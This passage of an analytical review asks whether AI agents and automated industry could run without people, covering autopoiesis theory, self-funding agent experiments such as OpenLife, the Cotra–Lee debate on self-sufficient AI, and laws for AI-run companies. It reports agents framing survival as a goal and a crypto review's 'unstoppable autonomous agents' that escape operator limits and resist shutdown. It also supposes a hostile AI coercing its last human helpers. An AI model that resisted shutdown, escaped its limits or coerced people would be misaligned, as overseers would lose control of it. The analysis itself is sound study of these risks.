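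6. If a self-producing system must also repel intruders, some deliveries can contain fakes that would ruin the robot if it installed them.

Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building such a robot. One objection is that its parts arrive ready-made, but he replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. If the robot must do some of the manufacturing, it could assemble a leg from three pieces. If the renewal must be continuous, it could live in an acidic place that eats away its shell, so that it has to keep coating itself with lacquer.

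The vitamin comparison is better than it first seems, because several vitamins become working parts of enzymes, so a human being would fail Rosen's condition if it were applied strictly. But the body builds nearly all of its parts from small molecules, whereas the robot at most joins a few finished pieces. The strike-out test would leave nothing unless the robot's legs, shell and processors were all included in the food set.

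Bich and Arnellos's objection also applies to most of the design, since they require a system to produce its parts and the robot only replaces them. The lacquer doesn't help much, because the acid is an attack from outside. The electromagnets answer the objection better, because they give the robot a structure that would collapse if it lost power, although the modules would be undamaged.

Schwitzgebel also suggests that several robots could form one self-producing group, recruiting and ejecting members to keep the group going. Somebody would still have to make the recruits. Adding a factory for legs and processors would solve that, but the factory's machines would need a maker too, and the design would soon grow into something like the six industries. The robot is good evidence that the idea of self-production doesn't require flesh, but much weaker evidence that anything as small as a robot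 could produce itself.

### Agency without much intelligence

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that machines could become dangerous in the way invasive species are, long before they become very intelligent. Intelligence alone doesn't make anything act, and bacteria were feeding and reproducing long before anything could think. Following Kauffman, Hossaini defines an agent as a system that produces its own catalysts, reproduces, and captures energy to run its metabolism. A bacterium meets this definition, but a virus doesn't because it is inert outside a cell.

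Hossaini's examples come from biology and robotics. Bees can solve counting tasks without a concept of number by flying past the items in a particular way, and so can digital systems modelled on them. In 1998 researchers described a crude robot with a simple neural network that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its limited vision and memory made the task easier. Hossaini argues that if such a machine could also make its own replacements, it could do widespread harm, as zebra mussels do.

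The examples show that simple machines can behave competently, but none of them feeds, repairs or copies itself, so the rest of the argument depends on that "if". Hossaini also uses "autocatalyze" for two different abilities, getting energy from the surroundings and producing one's own replacements. A solar-powered garden lamp can get its own energy. Producing replacements is much harder for machines than for bacteria, which build themselves from nearby molecules. A machine that needs chips needs a chip plant, and running one takes a lot of intelligence. It's therefore hard to see how a self-producing network could be stupid as a whole, though each machine in it might be.

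A computer virus copies itself easily, but only onto machines that people build and maintain, much as a biological virus uses the machinery of a cell. Hossaini places computer viruses somewhere between the physical and the living, and notes that they are not known to mutate spontaneously. He would audit the energy use of digital systems in case agents have already arisen on the internet unnoticed.

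In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) answered Hossaini in the same journal issue. They think any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who built it. In their view, a true agent maintains itself and makes its own material, whereas people design the hardware that AI runs on. That is true at present, but it would change if machines took over the work.

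Two of Soto and Sonnenschein's other arguments don't depend on present technology. One is that organisms have a history, because each comes from an earlier organism, but the first cell would fail that requirement. The other is that the functions of living things are inseparable from their particular materials, whereas one can make a hammer out of various things. If that is right, no machine will ever qualify. But they infer it from known organisms, which all share a common ancestor, so the evidence is effectively a single case. They also hold that an ecosystem has no agency even though it contains agents. By that reasoning, a network of machines might maintain itself without being an agent.

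### Can payments produce an economy?

In the 1980s the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann extended autopoiesis from cells to society, and in *Die Wirtschaft der Gesellschaft* (1988) he applied it to the economy. In his account, the economy consists of payments. Each payment is over as soon as somebody makes it, but it lets the recipient pay somebody else. The economy lasts only as long as payments keep leading to further payments. He places people in the economy's environment, although it could not exist without them.

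An economy made up of payments is as unstable as Bich and Arnellos require, since each payment vanishes at once. But payments do none of the physical work. People decide to pay, and people grow the food and run the banks' computers. Payments don't produce these people, even if wages help to feed them. Luhmann could answer that people are not parts of the economy, so the economy need not produce them, but this saves the theory by leaving out most of what keeps an economy going.

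Bich and Arnellos, writing about organisms and nervous systems, distinguish two kinds of closure, and the distinction helps here too. A system has operational closure if the results of its operations stay within it. It has organisational closure only if one can also trace the production of every component to processes inside it. Luhmann's payments fit operational closure, the weaker notion, which Varela used for autonomous systems in general, including ones that are not autopoietic. Operational closure leaves open where the payers and their equipment come from.

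AI agents change the objection somewhat. A payment can't create a new adult customer, but an agent with money could rent a server and start a copy of itself, which could then make its own payments. In that sense payments could produce payers, though only while something other than the payments kept the servers running.

### Does closure let in too much?

The philosopher Justin Garson has the opposite complaint, that tests of this kind are too easy to pass. In *Against Organizational Functions* (2017), he argues against the theory that a part has a function if its activity helps to maintain a system and thereby itself. The heart qualifies because it pumps the blood that keeps it alive. But so does a gas leak in an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose leaks a noxious gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because of what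 it does, but nobody thinks its function is to knock out scientists.

Defenders of the theory have added conditions. Some require that the system can maintain itself in several ways, and others that its parts do different jobs. Garson replies that panic disorder meets both. For example, someone feels light-headed in a yoga class, takes it for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards they watch for odd sensations, which makes another attack more likely, and they avoid yoga, so they never learn that the feeling was harmless. Both habits sustain the disorder, yet it seems wrong to say that its parts have functions. A third condition is that the activity must benefit the system, but Garson doubts that anyone can define that benefit in value-neutral terms.

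The strike-out test would remove the hose on the first pass, because its leak prevents a repair but makes neither the hose nor the gas. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that panic disorder is a cycle inside a larger closed system, the organism, and doesn't have closure of its own. Rider's main defence is that closure is a deliberately simplified model. Scientists should judge it by whether it leads to good experiments, as it has in research on how breast tissue grows, and not by whether it survives every counterexample.

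That defence doesn't help much with industry. A model of closure might help engineers trace which machines depend on which, but that wouldn't show whether a particular network could keep itself going. Garson's argument is limited too, because he is arguing against a theory of functions and allows that the same ideas might work as a theory of biological autonomy.

Closure alone is too broad a test for this question, because a closed set of machines may still need a technician. Rosen's condition excludes that case, but taken strictly it also excludes people, who need vitamins from food. A more useful test would measure how much of its equipment a network imports and how long it would last without those imports.

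### One program or a whole industry

The objections apply unevenly to a program and to a network that includes mines, power stations and robots.

| Objection | A single program | The industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| People supply the hardware (Jaeger; Soto and Sonnenschein) | Applies | Applies only while people do essential work |
| People supply the targets (Jaeger) | Applies | Applies to its agents, though not necessarily to the whole |
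| The parts are too stable (Bich and Arnellos) | Applies | Applies in part, since machines wear out slowly |
| Closure needs complex chemistry (Mossio and Bich) | Applies | Applies once no people are left in it |
| Payments don't produce payers | Not relevant | Applies to its market, but not to its factories |
| Life depends on its particular materials (Soto and Sonnenschein) | Applies | Applies |
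| Closure is too easy to achieve (Garson) | Little force, since a program lacks closure anyway | Applies, since the network could pass while it still needed people |

A program by itself doesn't meet the standard because it doesn't make or repair the computer it runs on. A more intelligent program would fail too, unless it also controlled the factories. Engineering could overcome every objection to the industrial network except the one about materials, which is mainly an objection to calling the network alive. If robots could mine the ore, make the chips and repair one another, the network would keep running whether or not biologists called it autopoietic.

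## How close are AI systems to running without people?

A program that cannot build or repair a computer might still pay for one. An agent with an income could rent a server, buy access to a language model and keep running for as long as it earned enough, even if its owner lost interest. People would still run the server, but software could cover its own expenses before it could do without people in other ways. Several groups tried to make agents self-funding in 2026.

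### Agents that have to earn their keep

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI agents whose only standing job was to keep themselves running. Each call to a language model took money from the agent's budget, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when its budget ran out. The agents had internet access, payment tools, and memory that persisted between sessions. Five ran on commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the sixth on a smaller local model.

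A timer started the first agent every five minutes, at a few cents each time. Early on, most of the agent's daily budget went on starting up and going idle again, so the researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

Over about twelve weeks, one of the agents composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another, called sami, wrote a blog, essays and a small game. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs, it warned the others about the site. The agents also signed each other's memory records as evidence that a member was still the same agent, and they drew up a procedure for agreeing that a member's computer had failed before restoring that agent elsewhere. One agent carelessly accepted an access key from a stranger's email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it.

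Almost none of the agents' work earned money. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running before it ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In June the agent sami collected twenty of its essays into a book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5, a third of one day's allowance. This was the first income that any of the agents had earned by itself, and sami took about a day to notice the sale.

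Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. First, the internet is built for human users, so phone checks, picture puzzles and sign-up forms kept the agents out of most places where they might have earned something. People had to create accounts for them and repair their failures. Second, the agents were much worse at finding problems worth solving than at solving problems they were given. Newer models may be better at finding problems, but websites would still require phone checks.

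The experiment is weak evidence that agents try to survive of their own accord. The software came with the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking", which the researchers removed in late April. They also told the agents that they were artificial life and no longer assistants. Afterwards the agents sent many more unprompted messages, but the researchers made several changes during the run and had no comparison group, so they cannot say how much each change contributed. If anything, these changes should have helped the agents support themselves, but the agents still could not.

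### Begging for tokens

A much larger group of agents had the same trouble earning money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands, most of them asking for money in some way. An agent called Yun had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and had gone 26 days without an order. It wrote that it ran on "an internal token budget that drains with every action", and it called looking for work "a survival mechanic".

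The company that runs iLands set that budget. In a statement that Smith (2026) reposted, its founder, Kaixin Tang, said that tokens on iLands are units of credit, with 1,000 worth roughly $1 of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so the starting balance lasts two to six weeks. An agent whose balance reaches zero goes into "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, of which 173 were in Deep Rest.

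Tang also said that iLands did not invent the scarcity, because electricity and computing cost money. They do, but the company decided to charge each agent for its own computing, and it chose the starting balance and the penalty for running out. It also pays much of the computing bill itself, so the small number of agents in Deep Rest does not show that the others earn enough to cover their computing.

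Koebler (2026) explains in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that ordinary users create the agents and could in theory profit from them. In practice, the services the agents offered by email for a fee included describing street-view pictures and explaining what an AI agent is. The philosopher Jeff Sebo counted about 40 of these emails in a week. Tang apologised to him and said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no person behind the emails. He may well be right, since an agent with a shrinking balance and an email account probably doesn't need an instruction to ask people for money. Still, unlike a cell's need for sugar, the agents' need for money would end if the company made tokens free.

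In some cases a single operator sets an agent's goal, budget and rules. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from an agent that had 24 hours to turn the $4.75 in its digital wallet into $10. By the agent's account, it also had a metered budget for model use and rules against forging documents or using its operator's identity.

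### Could anyone switch off an agent with money?

Digital money makes self-support easier because an agent can hold it without a bank account in a person's name. In June 2026 the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of university and industry researchers, published a review titled *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). It uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, which may also hold digital money and control social media accounts. Somebody might release such an agent on purpose, or an agent built to serve customers might escape the limits its operator had set. The review warns particularly about agents running on computers supplied by many independent parties, none of which has the authority or ability to step in. The law would also be hard to apply, because there might be no operator to hold responsible.

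An agent with its own money could still be stopped, because whoever sells it computing power can turn off the machine. Agents also mostly pay with digital tokens tied to the dollar, and Allen and colleagues point out that the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze those tokens and do so when sanctions require it. Allen and colleagues also report that existing models can copy themselves on a machine they already control but cannot yet manage the whole process on outside systems.

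Even if OpenLife's agents had sold a million books, people would still have had to make the chips.

### What self-sufficiency would require

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI. It would be reached when a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. This standard is slightly stricter than self-maintenance, because a network could keep replacing its worn-out parts without adding a copy.

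Electricity would be the first problem. Chips stop as soon as the power fails, so robots would have to take over repairing power stations, lines and cooling equipment almost at once. They would also have to maintain the buildings that house the chips, and all this work would only keep the AI systems running.

AI systems would need new chips to keep multiplying. For a while they could fit more copies of themselves onto existing chips by making their code more efficient, but Cotra expects these gains to run out. After that, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon and slice the silicon into wafers. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, would then help to turn the wafers into chips. The chips would need new data centres and power stations. The lithography machines would wear out, so the network would also have to include whoever makes their parts.

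Cotra thinks long-run growth would also require new science. The best mines run out, industrial heat and pollution change the environment, and a geomagnetic storm could damage the power grid. A network that only repeated what people do today would eventually face a problem that nobody had solved.

Self-sufficiency in this sense depends on what people have handed over as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be able to run a power station by directing robots, but if people had kept that job, there might be no robots at the station when they died. Cotra doesn't expect this gap to last. She thinks the firms that make chips and AI will automate their own work as fast as they can, and that regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by a couple of years at most.

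She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In her view, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries if a plague killed everyone in early 2036. She expects many people to find this absurd, including some who believe AI has already reached human level.

### Ten years or fifty

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, is among those who disagree. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was about 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

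Lee's main evidence is machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's wheeled sidewalk robots, which deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They needed no great invention, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because repairs and engineering use up its small profit margin. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but the company will need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

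The comparison fits mines and power lines better than it fits chip plants. A chip plant's owner doesn't need a city's permission to automate a night shift, and can afford a far more expensive robot than a sandwich shop can. Mines and power lines are more like sidewalks because they are exposed to the weather, each site differs from the next, and the work at any one site may be worth little.

### Hands and brains

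Both think today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects that control software limits the robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make robots already on the market much more useful, and progress could be sudden.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks harder but is easier for a robot, because it is mostly a matter of physics. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an essay in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that nobody yet has the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is no touch data to train robots on. Others reply that robots could use different senses, just as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse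 than eyes.

Having a skilled person operate a robot remotely should settle this disagreement fairly easily. If the person can use the robot to replace a pump, the robot's body is good enough and its software was the problem. If the person can't, Lee is right that its hands aren't good enough, at least for pumps. Lee allows that bad hands need not be an insurmountable obstacle, because a huge supply of cheap, reliable robots would make it possible to rebuild the world's machines with bigger knobs that robots could handle.

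### Repairs and numbers

Lee worries at least as much about upkeep. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week, the robot will not pay for itself, no matter how clever it is.

Cotra asked Lee whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would settle the matter, as long as everyone agreed the robots were good enough. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production starts. He did not think durability improves as predictably, and he compared it to the years Waymo spent going from handling 99% of situations to handling nearly all of them.

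Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Makers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. Its latest figures, reported on 4 December in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), add more than 16,000 for the third quarter, bringing the total for the first nine months to over 38,000.

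Other counts differ a good deal. TechNode (2026) gave about 19,100 for the first half of the year, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) described an industry report that put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The counts may well differ because they use different definitions of a humanoid robot or of a shipment. All the sources report either that nearly all the growth is in China or that Chinese firms lead the market, and none puts the world's output close to a million.

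Suppose makers ship 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year. By the end of 2036 they would have built about 100 million, the lower end of Lee's estimate of how many it would take to replace human workers. If each robot lasted three years, around 90 million would still be in service. If each lasted a week and nobody repaired it, only about a million would be working at any one time. Cotra's date is therefore compatible with fast but not absurd growth in production, provided the robots last and can do the work.

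Most of today's robots do not do that kind of work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% or so greeted or served people, 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics. About 4,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses, some of them for pilot projects. TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70%, but "commercial" may include shops and shows. According to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places.

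So the shipments support Cotra's view on the speed of manufacturing but are little help in judging Lee's objection. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. But in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company described long-term maintenance as an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype.

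### Know-how in the chip plants

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. AI systems that had learned from the textbooks would lack that knowledge too.

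Cotra answered that firms will train AI on this unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable, and that future systems may also learn well enough to work it out by trial and error. Lee wondered whether it would be so profitable, since replacing the workers saves their wages but might not make a plant run much faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants. Demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, and Collier noted that efforts to build chip plants in America run into a shortage of trained people.

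Lee's thought experiment is somewhat unfair to Cotra, because it removes the experts before anyone has learned from them. She forecasts that AI systems would work beside those experts for years and would already be doing their jobs when the plague came. But this answer works best for common problems. A fault that occurs once in fifteen years might never come up during the handover, and the one engineer who remembered its last occurrence would be gone. The AI systems would then have to work out the fix while the plant sat idle and their own chips aged.

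Neither Lee nor Cotra gives a figure for how automated chip plants are now. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work and that people stay mainly to fix things. Cotra would like somebody to find out how much of the physical work at TSMC is done by machines, and to do the same for the rest of the supply chain.

A single percentage would be a poor measure of how close AI systems are to running without people, since the loss of one technician closed all six industries in the invented network. A plant that needs people for 1% of its tasks may be no closer to running without them than a plant that needs them for 10%, if that 1% is hard to automate. A more useful measure would be how long a plant could run without people.

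### The last one per cent

Physical tasks throughout the economy also need people, such as climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable or crawling under a floor to connect one. Lee expects robots to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, because a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the parts. If so, people would remain essential even though they did very little of the work.

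The work left for people is also spread across many places. If the network needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when a machine jams. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to support a large AI population, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee said no, and suggested it would take tens of millions of people even at a stage when AI made all the decisions and people followed instructions through earpieces. He thinks that stage might come a decade or more before robots could take over completely.

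Collier pressed Cotra on the same point, asking who would bother to automate each of the thousands of obscure trades that supply chip production, even if firms have every reason to automate chip production itself. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Programmers once wrote separate software for arithmetic and for chess, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. She expects physical work to follow the same course, so nobody would have to automate the trades one at a time.

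That is a reasonable hope for skills, but the mine in Chile would also need a robot on site. Its owner would have to buy a machine to stand by for the rare jam, and has no reason to do so as long as a local worker is cheaper. Cotra's forecast therefore depends on robots becoming cheap as well as capable.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She cares more about how that number falls than about when it reaches zero. Once a few thousand people would be enough, a hostile AI system might be able to coerce or recruit them, and it could become dangerous without being self-sufficient.

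### Routes without humanoid robots

AI systems may not need robots to run without people. Cotra thinks that AI systems much more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January essay, she imagined something like bacteria that would multiply within hours and build themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would not need chip plants, telephone poles or a mine in Chile. They would also come much closer to what Mossio and Bich had in mind when they argued that only complex chemistry could produce a system that maintains itself.

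Lee does not rule this out, and his doubts about robots give it some support. Aeroplanes outdo birds in several ways, he says, yet nobody could build a machine that lands on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Similarly, steel and plastic may never match a hand that heals after a cut. But he thinks a different kind of technology could take decades to develop, even with very capable AI.

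Here they disagree about how fast extremely intelligent systems would make discoveries, and we can't learn much about that from robot shipments or chip plants. AI has recently solved famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but a self-copying microbe would have to work in a test tube, and experiments take time. This route seems to account for a good part of Cotra's confidence, since she says it is hard to assign it a very low probability.

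### Producing anything at all

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes an intermediate threshold of automation that she calls adequacy. A sector reaches it when removing all the people would, for the first time, cut output by less than 100%. Farming has not reached it. Machines do most of the physical work on a modern farm, but the harvest would still be zero, as it would have been a thousand years ago, if nobody could do any farm work.

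Cotra's two later milestones are parity, when losing the AI systems would hurt a sector more than losing the people, and supremacy, when the sector would produce more without any people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner can now only slow a chess program down.

She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and would not be very surprised if it had already reached it. But her best guess was that a research laboratory staffed only by agents would get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks. Adequacy in producing AI, which includes the chip plants, power stations and everything that supplies them, is further off. Outsiders could easily miss the point at which AI systems become adequate, because no company would hand its work to systems that could only just do it.

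A network can sustain itself only once every essential sector reaches adequacy, so the slowest sector determines when that happens. The sectors also have to produce enough. Suppose that chips last ten years and that, without people, the plants could produce only 5% of what they make now. The stock of working chips would shrink over the following decade to about 5% of its present size. The network might survive at that size, but only if the remaining chips could still run the mines, power stations and chip plants.

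## Why would a market build machines that serve no human customer?

Industry today produces for people, however many machines do the work. Even if robots could run the mines and chip plants, somebody would still have to order and pay for the metal and chips. In his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagined how people might stop being the customers too.

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, because each change raises profits. Later an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks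 that carry raw materials between automated firms, so the company no longer serves anybody, even though every decision made business sense.

### Two firms that need only each other

Alexander also gave a simpler example with two firms. One buys steel and sells mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and sells steel. Each accepts payment in money or, if the price is low enough, in the other's product. As long as a robot brings in more steel than its replacement uses up, the two firms could trade forever and fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody else wanted. He did not know whether a real, far more complicated economy could ever produce such a loop, but he noted that a single one would be enough.

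He then argued against his own example. The first firms had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. Later firms could sell to those firms, and so on, so each firm exists to meet human demand, directly or indirectly. Nobody demands a closed loop, so no firm would make money by setting one up. A rich person could pay for one, but he saw no reason why anyone would. Ownership works the same way. People funded the first firm, and if that firm invests in others, their shares should ultimately trace back to people. He called people the stockholders of last resort, though he added "is this right?"

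This history explains why nobody would build a loop from scratch, but one already exists. Mines buy machines made of steel, steelworks buy ore from mines, and people buy the surplus in the form of cars and fridges. If people stopped buying, the firms would normally shrink. They would carry on only if something else used the surplus, and we can't tell from how the firms began whether anything would.

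### Accident and drift

Alexander allowed that a loop might form by accident. His example is two pricing programs that raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million because each responded to the other's price. Neither seller wanted this, but the programs changed only a number on a web page, which costs almost nothing to maintain. Two firms that accidentally kept a mine open would have to pay for its electricity and repairs, and somebody would probably notice the bills.

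His other exception is drift. Suppose a hundred layers of suppliers separate a mining company from the people at the end of the chain, and each layer's aims are slightly skewed from those of the layer it serves. The hundredth layer's aims could then be very skewed.

How far the layers drift from what people want depends on whether their errors point the same way. Imagine that what people want lies due north, and that each layer aims one degree away from the layer it supplies. If every error is to the east, the hundredth layer aims 100 degrees from north, slightly away from what people want. If the errors fall east or west at random, most cancel out, and the hundredth layer is typically about 10 degrees off. Large drift therefore requires something that pushes most of the layers in the same direction. Competition for profit might do that, but Alexander's argument about layers doesn't show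 that it would.

Customers also correct errors. A firm that makes the wrong kind of steel loses its buyers. If people stop buying cars, orders fall for batteries and then for mining machines. Errors can build up only where buyers don't notice them, or where the buyers have also stopped serving people.

Alexander mentions, as a possible case of drift, a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London that would let traders exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't sure whose needs the platforms would serve. They would presumably make the traders richer, so the plan is better evidence that markets can waste effort than that firms can end up benefiting no humans.

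### Does an economy need human consumers?

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies run by AI could be each other's customers. It responds to a common objection that if machines did every job, people would have no wages and firms would have nobody to sell to. Firms trade to get something back, and another firm can supply it as well as a person can. Lions would eat all the food anyone gave them, but nobody feeds lions to get rich, because they give little in return. An AI company, by contrast, uses electricity much as a person uses food, and others can hire it to do work. Growth would be enough of a purpose for such an economy. A company could use its land to make goods, sell them to other companies and buy more land.

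This seems right about demand. In Leontief's equation, the output left over for outside users could consist entirely of goods firms buy to expand, and the equation would still balance. The objection also equates having few human customers with having none. As a commenter on the post noted, robots could build yachts for billionaires without any ordinary workers or shoppers.

An industry that sells only to itself could avoid collapsing like a bubble if its firms needed one another's steel, power and robots, because bubbles burst when investors discover that nobody wants what they have paid for. Human lenders would be a problem, however, because they would want repayment in something they could spend.

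cousin_it's reply is weaker on ownership. It begins with an AI company that already owns a plot of land. If people own the company, its growth can make them richer later, and they can demand a dividend. An automated industry that had reinvested everything for fifty years would look just like Alexander's loop from outside, but it would still serve its shareholders. It would stop serving people only if no person could claim the proceeds.

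Owning land also requires someone to keep others off it, and selling on credit requires someone to make the buyer pay. Courts and police do this today, and a government that protects a company's property can also tax or confiscate it. Firms could manage some trade without courts, since a firm that cheated would lose future business. Software can also enforce a payment in digital money, but it can't make a supplier deliver steel. In cousin_it's version, the companies grow "by economic and military means". The company with the strongest army could enforce its own claims, though the result would hardly be a market. So an economy could do without human customers, but the machines would first have to acquire property and be able to keep it.

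### Giving a machine an endowment

A person could give machines a goal other than serving customers. Alexander's example is a philanthropist who founds an automated charity to support research in mathematics. The charity would keep buying things for that purpose whatever anyone else wanted. Alexander didn't think this would matter much, because such a charity would be only as powerful as its share of the world's money. If charities like it held 0.1%, people would still direct the rest.

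But shares can change. Suppose a fund starts with 0.1% of the world's wealth and grows by 7% a year because it reinvests everything, while all other wealth grows by 3%. (These figures are invented, and a very large fund would struggle to keep earning 7%.) After about 180 years, it would own half of all wealth. A fund whose only instruction was to grow might grow like this, unlike a charity that spent its income on mathematicians.

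Other founders might have worse motives. *Human Indignity* (2018) raises the possibility of a "suicidal corporation" that another company creates to carry out some legal or illegal aim and then cease to exist, so that its creator avoids responsibility. Some founders would act out of curiosity, much as the OpenLife researchers did with their six agents. That partly answers Alexander's question about why anyone would finance a loop.

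A machine with no owner can still have human customers. Alexander also imagines a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. If the police arrested the programmer, the app would keep running and giving people rides.

### What company law allows

Ownerless firms have some precedent. Nobody owns the foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, for example, but people sit on its board and are answerable for what it does. A company with neither human owners nor human managers would be a much bigger change.

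American lawyers have debated since 2014 whether existing law lets a founder create a company run by a program, with no human members. The founder would set up a limited liability company (LLC), bind it to follow the program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. An AI agent probably could not start an LLC by itself in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, attributed this to the "human touches" in the state's rules, GovTech reported. Those rules would not stop a person from starting an LLC and leaving a program in charge.

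Argentina came closest to openly dropping the requirement for a human owner. *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 for "non-human corporations", which could have human shareholders but would not need any. Milei argued that AI businesses could not exist without limited liability, and compared the change to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. His deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe, according to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026).

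In August the government backed away from allowing automated companies with no human participation. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that someone would have to be responsible for each automated company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She spoke of human control, but she also said that a legal person, which can be another company, could fill the role. The final wording was still under discussion.

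The Delaware General Assembly is considering a bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), that would create an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, either a person or an ordinary Delaware company or trust. One AIC could not own another, but that rule alone would not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary company that owned the AIC. The draft also requires a human contact, limits each test to two years, and makes the owner swear that it can shut the agent down. It defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", which implies that somebody would have chosen them.

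Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November. Its supporters argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity would give courts a specific entity to hold liable for damages. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) sets out the usual worry about legal personhood for AI, which is that people could hide behind an artificial person that owns nothing. The draft bill partly addresses this worry by requiring the owner to keep enough money in the company to pay its debts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar company, which AI systems would run but people would create and ultimately own.

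A founder who disliked these conditions could register elsewhere. The Marshall Islands already permit decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly or wholly on software rules. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports a scenario from Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in which thousands of AI-run companies register there and do business in America and Europe. When regulators pursue one, the others create new companies to hold its assets. At least four American states ban legal personhood for AI, but those bans would not affect an ordinary company run by software.

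Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable person with real control over it, but they admit that they don't know how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. Alexander's stockholders of last resort have the same problem, because a paid stand-in could be the only registered shareholder without choosing the company's goals or keeping its profits.

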